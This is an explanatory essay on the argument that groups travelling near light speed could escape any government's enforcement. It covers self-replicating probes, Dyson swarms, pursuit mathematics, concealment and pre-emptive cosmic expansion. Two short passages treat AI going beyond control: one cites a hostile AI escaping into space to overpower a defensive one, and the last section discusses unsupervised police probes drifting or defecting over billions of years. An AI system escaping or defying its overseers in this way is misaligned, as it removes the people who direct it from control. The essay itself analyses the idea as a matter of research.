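# "Outrunning the Law": the argument that expansion across the universe escapes legal control

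## The 2015 chapter, its assumptions and the cost of expansion

"Outrunning the law" is the argument that people who can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and build what they need on arrival, can put themselves beyond the reach of any government. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh made it in *Outrunning the law* (2015), a book chapter about liberty in space. They asked how groups in space will deal with one another when law enforcers are chasing criminals, or when a powerful group is trying to constrain a weaker one. They concluded that competing groups are likely either to flee fast enough to escape pursuit or to expand en masse and claim as many resources as possible. A powerful group has an extra reason to expand, because arriving first lets it stop others from escaping. The shape of human society in space may then depend on which groups expand first, and in what circumstances.

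The difficulty lies more in enforcement (the practical ability to make people obey) than in jurisdiction (the legal right to make rules for them), because a state can keep a valid legal claim over people it can no longer reach. Here, the dominant group is whichever state, civilisation or other power tries to enforce rules on everyone else. A fugitive group is any smaller group, criminal or oppressed, that leaves to escape it.

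The chapter began as a talk at a two-day meeting on what freedom would mean beyond the Earth, held in London in June 2013 by the UK Centre for Astrobiology and the British Interplanetary Society. In the programme, which survives in PhilEvents' *Extraterrestrial liberty*, Armstrong's title ends with the claim that easy intergalactic colonisation "poses unique challenges for star-spanning civilizations". Most of the essays in the Springer volume that followed grew out of the meeting. Its editor, the Edinburgh astrobiologist Charles Cockell, was mainly worried about confinement, because settlers who depend on shared machinery for air and water are easy to tyrannise. Armstrong and his co-authors started instead from the size of space. In his introduction to *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, Cockell (2015) summarised their argument that those who set off early enough, at a fraction of the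 speed of light, cannot be caught, and that tyrants or whole civilisations who realise this may begin a mass colonisation to forestall such an escape.

The argument depends on the physical and engineering claim that expansion and escape will both be "relatively easy for any reasonably-sized space-faring group". If leaving took the resources of an entire civilisation, no smaller group could flee its laws.

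### Two assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues derived the claim from two assumptions. The first is recursive manufacturing, in which a group uses newly reached resources to enlarge its manufacturing base, then uses the larger base to reach and exploit more resources. The second is that future humans will be able to copy or co-opt natural processes, including some mental processes.

Both have close counterparts in an earlier paper by two of the three, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out to show that colonising every reachable galaxy is a modest project by astronomical standards. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no aliens have turned up, by adding millions of galaxies to the places aliens could have come from. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known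 physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve, without a finished design.

"Outrunning the Law" first assumes that anything possible in nature can eventually happen under human control. Because bacteria copy themselves and brains think, it counts self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence among the technologies available over "the next few millennia". It allows for unusual routes to both, such as reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains. It also assumes that people can automate any task they can perform, including building factories. Once factories can build factories, a process called recursive manufacturing, a project's size is no obstacle as long as there is enough energy and time.

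In a later talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) called completing the manufacturing loop the main assumption. If machines can mine, refine, build collectors and use the new power to mine more, growth is exponential and even an inefficient loop is enough. If some step always needs supplies or repairs from outside, the rest of the calculation doesn't apply.

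### Taking Mercury apart

The energy for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm, which is many solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed building one out of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Mirrors can be far thinner than that, so Mercury has more than enough metal.

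Overcoming Mercury's gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the solar collectors would have to supply. The scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. It assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy and that a tenth of that energy is used to launch material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest is used for processing or lost. It also assumes that half of the material is usable for collectors, and that turning rock into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

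On those figures, one square kilometre of collector can lift the material for more than six hundred others in five years. Six multiplications of that size turn the first panel into a swarm that encloses the Sun, so the job takes decades. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model it takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass lifted in the last four years.

A swarm this dense needs constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimated the time before a typical collector hits another as roughly one orbit divided by the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. A full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself within about a year if its guidance were switched off, because every collision produces fragments that destroy more collectors. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which uses the Mercury loop for a different purpose and also estimates that construction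 would take decades, gives the same warning about maintaining large swarms for long periods. This is a serious problem for a civilisation that plans to live off its swarm. The launches need full power for only a few hours, so for them the danger is mostly in the last years of construction, when the orbits fill up and the steering already has to work.

### Sending probes everywhere at once

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed sending probes directly to a vast number of distant targets, an approach they called high fan-out. Earlier writers on space settlement had usually pictured a frontier that advances from star to star, with a pause at each to gather resources. Probes can skip these stops because a longer journey through empty space takes more time but requires very little else. Two or three stages would then be enough to reach every star that could ever be reached.

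Each target gets a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft whose payload can use materials at its destination to build other machines and copies of itself. This payload, excluding the rocket and fuel, is the replicator, and the chapter assumes it has a mass of 30 grams. The figure is based on an analogy with living things. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, which runs on sunlight and makes more acorns. A replicator landing on an asteroid would also need limbs, tools and a controlling AI, so it is assumed to be heavier. Its data would add almost no mass, since DNA already stores about 10²¹ bits per gram.

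Fixed launchers, such as long rows of electromagnetic coils, give the probe its speed. It carries fuel only to stop, and even that dominates its mass. For a rocket with exhaust speed $v_e$ that has to shed a speed $v$, the ratio of starting mass $m_0$ to final mass $m_1$ is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{v_e/c}\right).$$

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of 8.43% of light speed. Stopping 30 grams from 80% of light speed then takes a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which they rounded up to 15. They matched each type of rocket with a speed it could brake from, and added a probe with no braking rocket for galaxies so remote that the expansion of the universe does most of the slowing.

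| Braking | Launch speed | Probe mass | Kinetic energy per probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes sent | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of *c* | 35 t | 4.87 × 10²⁰ J | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of *c* | 15 t | 8.99 × 10²⁰ J | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
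| Antimatter | 99% of *c* | 5 kg | 2.74 × 10¹⁸ J | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% of *c* | 1 kg | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ J | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times are calculated on the assumption that a third of the Sun's output reaches the launchers, which convert half of it into kinetic energy. Fusion needs the most energy, and the six hours in the title is the time for that case. The number of reachable galaxies is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating, so nothing launched today can ever get past a certain distance, called the reachability horizon.

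The preprint of the paper contains two errors. It gives the energy for the one-kilogram probe as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, but the stated total for all such probes, 9.05 × 10²⁸ joules, matches the correct figure of 5.47 × 10¹⁷. In one place, it also gives the greatest distance at 99% of light speed as 4.09 megaparsecs instead of 4.09 gigaparsecs, which is a thousand times larger (a parsec is about 3.26 light years).

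### The price of a single escape

A fugitive group has no need to reach 762 million galaxies. It needs one probe to arrive somewhere. For the 15-tonne fusion probe, a launcher that is 50% efficient must draw

$$\frac{8.99\times10^{20}\ \text{J}}{0.5} \approx 1.8\times10^{21}\ \text{J}.$$

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). One launch would use about three years of that supply, and no group on Earth could provide that much energy or hide its use. A finished Dyson swarm, at one-third efficiency, would deliver the same energy in 14 microseconds.

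The group would not have to own the swarm either. A billionth of its output would power the launch in about four hours, whereas the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury would take about 19,000 years. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) identifies energy as the primary obstacle to interstellar travel, which is surely right for a civilisation without a swarm. Small groups could easily get enough energy to escape only after somebody, most likely the dominant group, had built an economy on the scale of a star.

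A launch also takes more than energy. The 2013 paper leaves the launcher largely undesigned, and it would have to be enormous. A coil launcher that accelerates a probe at a thousand times Earth's gravity would have to be about 40 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach 80% of light speed. At a hundred thousand times Earth's gravity, it would still span two-fifths of that distance. In an interview about the paper with Muehlhauser, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg called such machines feasible but cumbersome and thought lasers more promising. But lasers also need large equipment. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, calculated that a 100-gigawatt laser needs an array of telescopes with an effective aperture of about a kilometre just to bring a very light sail to 8.5% of light speed. A fugitive group might therefore find the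 energy easily and still depend on equipment that everyone can see.

### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg regarded their assumptions about dust and about rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design.

They assumed that a probe could survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99% of light speed, a grain roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across delivers that much. If each cubic centimetre of space holds $\rho$ grains large enough to destroy a probe, and a probe of frontal area $A$ travels a distance $d$, the number of probes needed for one expected arrival is $R = e^{dA\rho}$. For a frontal area of one square centimetre and the longest journey, they calculated that 31 probes were needed and allowed for 40 to be safe. For the slower probes, the number needed was below two.

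Their value for the density came from an upper limit based on X-ray observations of a distant quasar. *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust* (2012) analysed the same observations more carefully and raised the limit fivefold. The number of probes depends exponentially on the density, so if the dust were five times denser, the 31 probes would become nearly 30 million. The increase would be much smaller in the 80% case, from fewer than two probes per galaxy to fewer than 32, and from six hours to at most four days. Both density figures are upper limits, so the true density may be well below either.

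Later observations have not settled the question. In *A Detection of Circumgalactic Dust at Megaparsec Scales with Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, McCleary, Huff and colleagues (2025) found dust at least a megaparsec from galaxies, in a region that earlier work had estimated to hold about as much dust as the galaxies themselves. But they detected it by how it dims and reddens background light, and grains far smaller than the dangerous ones cause most of that effect.

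The 2013 paper warned that ten times as much large dust would make it problematic to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. That looks too pessimistic by the paper's own formula. As Sandberg told Muehlhauser, a single probe could be expected to travel 1,194 megaparsecs before a fatal collision, and the local supercluster is 33 megaparsecs across, so even 36 times the assumed density would leave all of it within reach.

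Dust can be a few million times denser inside the Milky Way than outside it, by Sandberg's estimate, which cuts the safe distance to about a thousand parsecs. The number of large grains is poorly known. *The optical constants and grain sizes of interstellar dust* (2025) studied X-rays that Milky Way dust scattered from a gamma-ray burst, and could not rule out grains larger than a thousandth of a millimetre. A probe leaving the Sun would need a shield or would have to leave the dusty disc first. Simulations that Bailer-Jones cites suggest that a centimetre of graphite or quartz stops all but the largest grains at 5 to 10% of light speed. At 80% of light speed, a grain carries about 130 times the energy it has at 10%. Sandberg said that he and Armstrong had found, in informal, unpublished calculations, that atomically precise shielding would be good enough for interstellar trips.

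### Rockets

The fusion rocket is the weaker assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg took their efficiency from the reaction of deuterium with tritium, counted all of its energy as thrust, and then set aside 5% of the rocket's mass for structure. That reaction puts about four-fifths of its energy into a neutron, and Bailer-Jones points out that a magnetic nozzle cannot direct neutrons because they have no charge. Fusing deuterium with helium-3 would avoid this problem because both products are charged, and it would release slightly more energy. The assumed exhaust speed is harder to justify. Daedalus, a detailed fusion rocket design that the British Interplanetary Society produced in the 1970s, was to have an exhaust speed of 3.3% of light speed, well under half of what the 2013 paper assumes.

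At 3.3%, the rocket equation raises the probe's mass from 15 tonnes to about nine billion tonnes, and a single launch would take more than two hours of the whole swarm's output. At half the speed of light, the same engine needs a probe of only about 500 tonnes, and a launch would take 110 microseconds of output. A fugitive group with a poor engine could therefore still leave, but at a much lower speed, which may matter a good deal if it is being pursued.

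A probe may be able to stop without carrying fuel. A magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop that drags against charged particles in space, could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries, according to a result Sandberg quoted to Muehlhauser. Bailer-Jones expects such sails to weigh tonnes, which is far too heavy for a 30-gram craft but no heavier than the fuel they would replace. Armstrong described another method, which he credited to the engineer Eric Drexler. The probe fires its payload backwards from a gun, or the payload unfolds a light sail and the probe slows it with a laser. No one has tested any of these methods at such speeds.

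### How small can a replicator be?

The figures so far assume a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg also set a cautious upper bound of 500 tonnes, based on a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 and that would have taken 500 years to copy itself. In the fusion case, the heavier replicator increases the time needed from six hours to 11,400 years. They called that insignificant on a cosmic scale, and for a patient civilisation it is. Sandberg warned in the interview that with a fusion reactor 45% less efficient, the 500-tonne version would need a billion years.

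A fusion probe with a 500-tonne replicator weighs 250 million tonnes at launch and requires 3 × 10²⁸ joules, about four minutes of the entire swarm's output. A small group with a billionth share of that output could collect enough energy to launch the light probe in an afternoon, but would need 7,500 years to launch this one. This number, more than any other in the calculation, determines whether the chapter's fugitives can be a sect or a criminal gang, or have to be something closer to a rival civilisation.

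The 30-gram figure is still a guess. Armstrong said in his 2018 talk that many people find it ridiculous, and that he could not tell whether they meant too heavy or too light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, favours small probes for fast missions because they need less fuel. But large probes may be easier to build. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, regards self-replication as a near-term capability, but he has large machines in mind and judges them more feasible than microscopic ones. If he is right, the first replicators will be heavy, and escape using little energy will have to wait for miniaturisation or for a way to brake without rockets. Braking without rockets could be enough. If a sail or laser system stopped a 500-tonne replicator and only doubled its mass, a launch at 80% of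 light speed would take about a thousandth of a second of the swarm's output, or eleven days of output for the group with a billionth share.

Copying errors could also build up from one generation of machines to the next. Ellery thinks error-correcting codes and a fixed limit on the number of generations can contain them. High fan-out helps too, because it needs few generations of probes between the origin and the last star.

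*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that expansion does not require perfect self-replication. Machines that copy themselves in part, repair what they can, scavenge, and carry modular spares could still spread, with new probes occasionally leaving from well-established sites. That suits a dominant group, which has such sites and can supply the missing parts. A fugitive group that has cut its ties has nobody to send it spares, so it needs the complete replicator from the start.

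## When a fugitive group can and cannot be caught

The argument that early leavers cannot be caught has four premises:

1. A small group can afford to leave.
2. No pursuer can travel faster than light.
3. The pursuer starts later than the fugitives.
4. The pursuer may not know which way they went.

The resources needed to leave depend mostly on the replicator's mass. The light-speed limit is as well established as anything in physics, but it protects fugitives less than it seems to, because they also travel slower than light and a faster pursuer can gain on them. The argument therefore depends mostly on pursuers starting late and not knowing which way the fugitives went. Armstrong and Sandberg relied on both in 2013, when they imagined a group heading for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that, by the time the dominant culture works out the direction, it is too late to follow.

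### A chase without cosmic expansion

Suppose first that space does not expand. Fugitives leave at speed $v_1$, and police leave the same place $d$ years later at a higher speed $v_2$. With speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the police draw level at a distance, in light-years, of

$$x = \frac{d\,v_1 v_2}{v_2 - v_1}.$$

How far fugitives get before police catch them depends far more on the gap between the two speeds than on the speeds themselves. If the fugitives have a ten-year head start and travel at 80% of light speed, police at 99% catch them after about 42 light-years. With the same head start, fugitives at 99% travel about 1,100 light-years before police at 99.9% catch them.

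After catching up with the fugitives, the police would still have to stop them. In the first case they would pass the fugitives at about 91% of light speed and would have to hit a very small target. It would be easier to reach the destination first, which the police can do if it lies more than 42 light-years away and they know where it is. If the destination is nearer, the fugitives arrive first. At 20 light-years, they would have about five years before the police arrived. Without expansion, then, a head start over a faster and well-informed pursuer only gives the fugitives time, though a few years may be enough to build something that is hard to remove.

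Fugitives also benefit from starting far from the police. Armstrong and Sandberg thought escape more plausible for a civilisation spread over several star systems, and the formula supports them. If the fugitives leave from a star ten light-years from the nearest police and head directly away, the news takes ten years to reach the police, who need another ten to reach the starting point. The effective head start is about 20 years, which raises the 42 light-years to 84.

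### The reachability horizon

In the real universe, the reachability horizon also limits how far anyone can flee or follow. Cosmologists call it the event horizon and give its distance in terms of where galaxies are today. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, so most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images are already beyond it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a technical report on settling the universe quickly, gave 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15.4 billion light-years. The two figures differ mostly because the calculations used different measured expansion rates.

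A probe slower than light cannot travel as far as light can. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched at 50%, 80% and 99% of light speed can reach 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 billion parsecs. The slower probes' ranges are shorter than their launch speeds suggest, because the expansion of the universe reduces the momentum of a coasting probe. By the time distances between galaxies have doubled, a probe launched at 99% of light speed has slowed to 96%, and one launched at 80% has slowed to 55%.

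Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe travelling at 80% of light speed can reach only $(2.33/4.09)^3$, or 18.5%, of the space that a probe at 99% can reach. If the fugitives have the faster probe, the pursuers can never reach the other 81.5%, however soon they leave.

That figure assumes that both sides coast. Ord points out that if a probe maintains its speed, for example by stopping at waystations and accelerating again, the distance it can reach is proportional to that speed. If both sides do this, police cannot reach $1-(0.80/0.99)^3$, or 47%, of the volume the fugitives can reach. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong in which re-acceleration adds about 60% to the reach of a probe launched at 80% of the speed of light. If police use waystations and fugitives coast, police therefore cannot reach only about 24% of the fugitives' volume. A dominant group is more likely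 than the fugitives to have waystations.

The horizon is also irrelevant to anyone who stays nearby. Gravity holds the fifty-odd galaxies of the Local Group together, so expansion will never separate them. Ord estimates that even the galaxies just outside the group will stay within reach of light for roughly another 150 billion years.

### How early is early enough?

In the cases so far, the horizon has protected fugitives who are faster than the police. The harder case is a pursuer who is faster than the fugitives but starts later. The physicist Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, offers a convenient way to calculate this. He starts with the horizon distance $R$ and, for each stage of a mission, including waiting, subtracts the distance that light could have travelled in that time.

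Suppose that both sides keep up their speeds. Fugitives can reach at most $v_1R$. Police who wait while light travels a distance $D$ can reach at most $v_2(R-D)$. Some of the fugitives' destinations are out of the police's reach only if

$$D > R\left(1-\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right).$$

For delays of up to a few hundred million years, $D$ in light-years is nearly equal to the delay in years. With Ord's value for $R$, the results are unfavorable to fugitives.

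| Fugitives' speed | Police speed | Distance at which a ten-year lead is lost | Lead needed before any destination is permanently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of *c* | 99% of *c* | 42 light-years | 3.6 billion years |
| 99% of *c* | 99.9% of *c* | 1,100 light-years | 150 million years |
| 99.9% of *c* | 99.99% of *c* | 11,100 light-years | 15 million years |

Even with those leads, only destinations at the very limit of the fugitives' reach become safe. A ten-year lead is enough only if the police are faster by less than about six parts in ten billion.

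By Ord's figures, a light-speed traveller who waits a year loses about one light-year of a 16.5-billion-light-year reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the volume, and waiting a hundred million years about 2%. About three of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year. So if fugitives leave ten years before the police, and both travel at practically the same speed, close to that of light, about 30 galaxies will be permanently beyond the police, who can reach all the others ten years after the fugitives.

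Sandberg cites the 2015 chapter for the claim that one group can permanently outrun another by settling beyond its horizon, and says that even a slower group can do this with a large enough head start in space or time. This is correct, but no fugitive could count on the kind of head start in time that this requires. The horizon alone will rarely protect a fugitive from a faster, well-informed pursuer who sets out promptly.

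### If the acceleration does not last

A horizon of this kind exists only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and cosmologists are less sure of that than they were in 2015. *The CosmoVerse White Paper* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars by DESI, an instrument that maps the expansion. The survey favours dark energy that changes over time, with a significance of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on which set of supernovae it is combined with. Physicists usually want five sigma for a discovery. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. One model they fitted gave a 93.8% preference for a future change that may end in the universe collapsing.

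The question was still open in November 2026. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) called a collapse a remote possibility. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of another large galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory either.

Whether a fugitive group can be caught depends on whether the universe's expansion stops accelerating. Ord explains this with a number $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, $w$ is −1. Anywhere between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If $w$ rises above −1/3 and stays there, that limit disappears, and a faster pursuer who knew the fugitives' route would always catch up eventually. If the universe collapsed, both fugitives and police would have a limited time left.

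### Races between unequal groups

Sandberg's report treats the contest as a race between two groups that start from the same place and want the same destinations. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins by sending the same probes to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster.

The poorer group could aim at fewer targets. With a tenth of its rival's resources and a hundredth as many targets, it could put ten times as much energy into each probe. But if the rival knows which targets the poorer group has chosen, it can reach all of them first using a little over a tenth of its own resources. The poorer group therefore has to keep its choice secret or make it at random. This is easier for fugitives than for a group trying to claim territory, because fugitives need only one destination and hardly care which one it is.

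Waiting can also pay. Over a distance $L$, a later and faster ship arrives first if

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d,$$

which is the pursuit formula rearranged. Over a billion light-years, Sandberg notes, a gain of one billionth of light speed is worth a year's wait. The rule also changes what a head start means. Suppose a group leaves at 50% of light speed, and a century later its former rulers can build ships that do 80%. The rulers will be first at every destination more than 133 light-years away. A late start is a handicap only if the pursuer has not spent the time improving its engines.

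Sandberg infers that rational competitors may all wait until their technology stops improving, and then the richer one wins again. He suggests that the weaker side may therefore do better to launch early and in secret. The 133 light-year figure shows that this depends heavily on secrecy, because an early, slow ship has to stop close to home if anyone notices it.

A group can also gather resources nearby before setting out. In Sandberg's example, the target is 200 light-years away. The first group has 80% of a solar system's resources and goes straight there at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of light speed, so going straight there would take about 360 years. If it first expands locally and uses the added resources to build faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. It arrives first only if it gathers for between seven and 40 years.

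The model assumes that new resources are usable almost at once. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated a delay of about 40 years, which is longer than the 26-year margin here but would hardly matter in a race of two million light-years. Sandberg also calls the first group's plan a major strategic mistake, because the group could have taken the nearby sites itself. But gathering resources first is a poor plan for fugitives, because it keeps them close to the people they are running from. It suits the police much better, because a government can spend a decade or two collecting energy from neighbouring stars and still overtake a fast ship that has escaped, if the journey is long enough.

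### A shared speed limit

If both sides travel at the same speed, the pursuit formula has no solution and the fugitives keep their lead forever. This could happen if physical hazards, rather than budgets, set the top speed. These hazards include dust and interstellar gas, which at these speeds strikes the probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg's estimate implies that the gas would heat a one-metre cubic probe to the melting point of iron at 99.7% of light speed. At such a limit, he writes, extra resources give neither side an advantage, and launching becomes a gamble on which probe survives the trip. A desperate group might then send probes that will probably fail.

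I doubt the limit would be exactly the same for both sides. A metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre heats up much less than the cube and could go at 99.995% of light speed. Police in the cylinder would need about 3,000 light-years to make up a ten-year lead held by fugitives in the cube. Heavier shields also raise the speed at which dust becomes fatal, and the richer side can afford to launch more mass. Still, there are a great many stars within 3,000 light-years, so even a roughly equal limit would help fugitives who plan to stop within the galaxy.

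### Hiding

Concealment helps fugitives more than any realistic head start. Suppose the police know that a group has left but can find out where it went only by seeing signs of a new settlement. A group that settles 100 light-years away then has about 200 years before the police arrive, because light from the settlement takes a century to reach home and the police take slightly more than a century to follow.

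On the largest scales, the horizon makes this protection permanent. Olson calculated that when a civilisation expands at close to the speed of light, settlements in seven-eighths of the volume it finally occupies are too far away ever to signal home. Even at 26% of light speed, the share is half. To catch fugitives, police also need time to travel to them after the signal arrives. If both sides travel at 99% of light speed, there is enough time for the fugitives' trip, the light's return and the police's trip only if the fugitives settle within about 5.5 billion light-years. That region is 4% of the volume they can reach. In the other 96%, police can never reach a group whose destination stays unknown until it settles.

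A fugitive group seems easiest to detect at launch, because a launcher large enough to reach these speeds is hard to conceal and its direction reveals the probe's. Even then, pursuers would know only the probe's line of travel, and it could stop at many places along that line. The flight is easier to hide, since the probe is small and coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that astronomers on Earth would be lucky to notice the brief radiation from an alien probe's braking, and that probes could then spread through a galaxy discreetly. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm, however, could build far better telescopes than those on Earth.

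After arrival, fugitives can avoid drawing attention. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could stay invisible by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer leave the region the civilisation will eventually settle. Fugitives could similarly postpone their large projects until light from them would reach home too late for anyone to respond. They would lose some starlight and have to wait a long time, and every faction among them would have to keep to the delay.

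The other tactic that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed is a mass exodus, with so many probes leaving in so many directions that the dominant group cannot catch them all. The fugitives need only one probe to escape. If the dominant group stops each probe with 99% probability, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% with a hundred probes and over 99% with five hundred. The chase also takes a lot of energy, because a kilogram at 99% of light speed has nine times the kinetic energy of a kilogram at 80%.

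But police who controlled a whole swarm would not have to chase probes one by one. With light replicators, they could use a few hours of the swarm's output to send a probe to every galaxy in reach, without knowing where the fugitives had gone. If the police probes left ten years later but travelled at 99% of light speed, and the fugitives at 80%, the police would still reach every galaxy outside the Milky Way first. The fugitives would then have to find a star that the police had not yet reached, in a galaxy that may have a hundred billion stars.

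## Expanding first to prevent escape

A dominant group that can send a probe to every reachable galaxy can act before anybody flees. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in 2013 that the best way to prevent escape is to reach the destinations first. The group would send police probes to most of the universe, where they would remain to prevent unauthorised settlement or change. The probes could be unobtrusive, and with good enough backups they could stay in place indefinitely. The group might not want to use any of the places it guarded. This is pre-emptive expansion, which means settling places first so that nobody else can use them or escape to them.

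Fear of outsiders could lead to the same result. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined several civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty, but each worries that another will seize galaxies and use them against the rest. Each knows that the others reason the same way and would see its defensive measures as an attack. Because taking the universe would take so few resources, they argued, none of them has a good reason to hold back. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* similarly argues that a defensive AI that stayed on Earth might lose to a hostile one that had escaped and used resources in space to build a giant laser or redirect an asteroid.

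If the police send one probe to each galaxy, it still has to build launchers there and send copies to every star. Whether fugitives can get in before it finishes depends on how fast each side travels. Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so police travelling at 99% of light speed arrive about 600,000 years before fugitives who left at the same time at 80%, which is long enough for the police to fill the galaxy. If both travel at the same speed and the police are only ten years ahead, the fugitives will find nearly every star unoccupied.

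### Holding a star

In his model of races between settlers, Sandberg assumed that nobody can take a place that another group has already claimed. He reasoned that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can destroy its resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then have used up a lot of its own resources to get there and gained none. Sandberg noted that this would not deter an invader who wants something other than resources.

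That exception favours the police. Fugitives who attack a star that police already hold need its raw materials. The police never planned to use the star, so they lose little by destroying those materials. Their threat to do so is credible, and the fugitives would do better to go elsewhere. If the fugitives arrived first and the police attack them, the same threat would not deter the police, who want the settlement gone and would be helped by the destruction of its resources.

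Fugitives who arrive first would have to rely on ordinary defence, which may be fairly good. The economist Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier* that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. He added that attackers might still have the resources for weapons that could destroy a settlement from a distance.

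On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each using the energy of all its stars. The attacker's lasers might deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second (Wiblin said a "few microseconds", which is too short). But an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it will miss anything that has changed course unpredictably. Projectiles can steer, but if they travel at 90% of light speed, the defender has up to a quarter of a million years' warning and only needs to nudge them aside. Invading ships have to brake, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concluded that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it.

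This applies to defenders who have prepared by scattering their people among moving habitats and watching every approach. An unobtrusive police probe that leaves its star system untouched has made no such preparations, and it has no industry or large lasers. It might build them if it detects a fugitive's braking rocket in time. A dominant group may therefore be unable to hold the universe with guards that barely disturb it.

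The defender's advantage also helps fugitives at any star they reach before the police. Police who arrive later could bombard a fixed settlement, but would find it much harder to remove people from scattered habitats. Expanding first to prevent escape therefore works only if the expansion is nearly complete before anyone leaves.

### Keeping distant police loyal

An order from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach police in Andromeda, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off everyone outside the Local Group. The police would therefore have to stay loyal without supervision.

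Hanson's earlier paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), gives a reason to doubt that they would. He modelled colonisation as a series of hops, in which "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow, and send out more seeds. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive gets each one. If an oasis launches $N$ seeds and $A$ must leave for one to arrive safely, the number of successful offspring at the frontier is

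$$G = \frac{N}{A}.$$

If $G$ is greater than one, some colonists can trade a little growth for speed, by leaving sooner or flying farther, without dying out. Their descendants then become the new frontier. This continues until the frontier moves at the highest speed that still allows $G = 1$, meaning that on average only one seed from each oasis survives. By then, the colonists at the front are the ones who care most about staying there. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

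Police who had evolved in this way would be good at racing ahead and bad at staying to guard anything. They might also waste resources by using them too early. Sandberg, citing earlier work, estimated that this could lose a factor of 10³⁰ in value, because the resources would be worth so much more in the far future.

Armstrong and Sandberg replied that Hanson's model relies on short jumps between colonies, which means many generations in which values can drift. High fan-out, where each colony launches many probes, needs as few as two steps. Their description is slightly unfair to Hanson, whose seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, but his model still needs many generations. A probe launched at 80% of light speed can reach about 7.6 billion light-years, and covering that distance would take 7,600 generations even in hops of a million light-years.

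The reply deals with drift from one generation to the next, but a police probe may have to wait for billions of years, and damage, faulty repairs or its own reasoning could change it during that time. A single defector could then set off Hanson's process by making short hops to empty places. In a fully policed universe it would find a guard at every star, so disloyalty would be much more dangerous if coverage were patchy.

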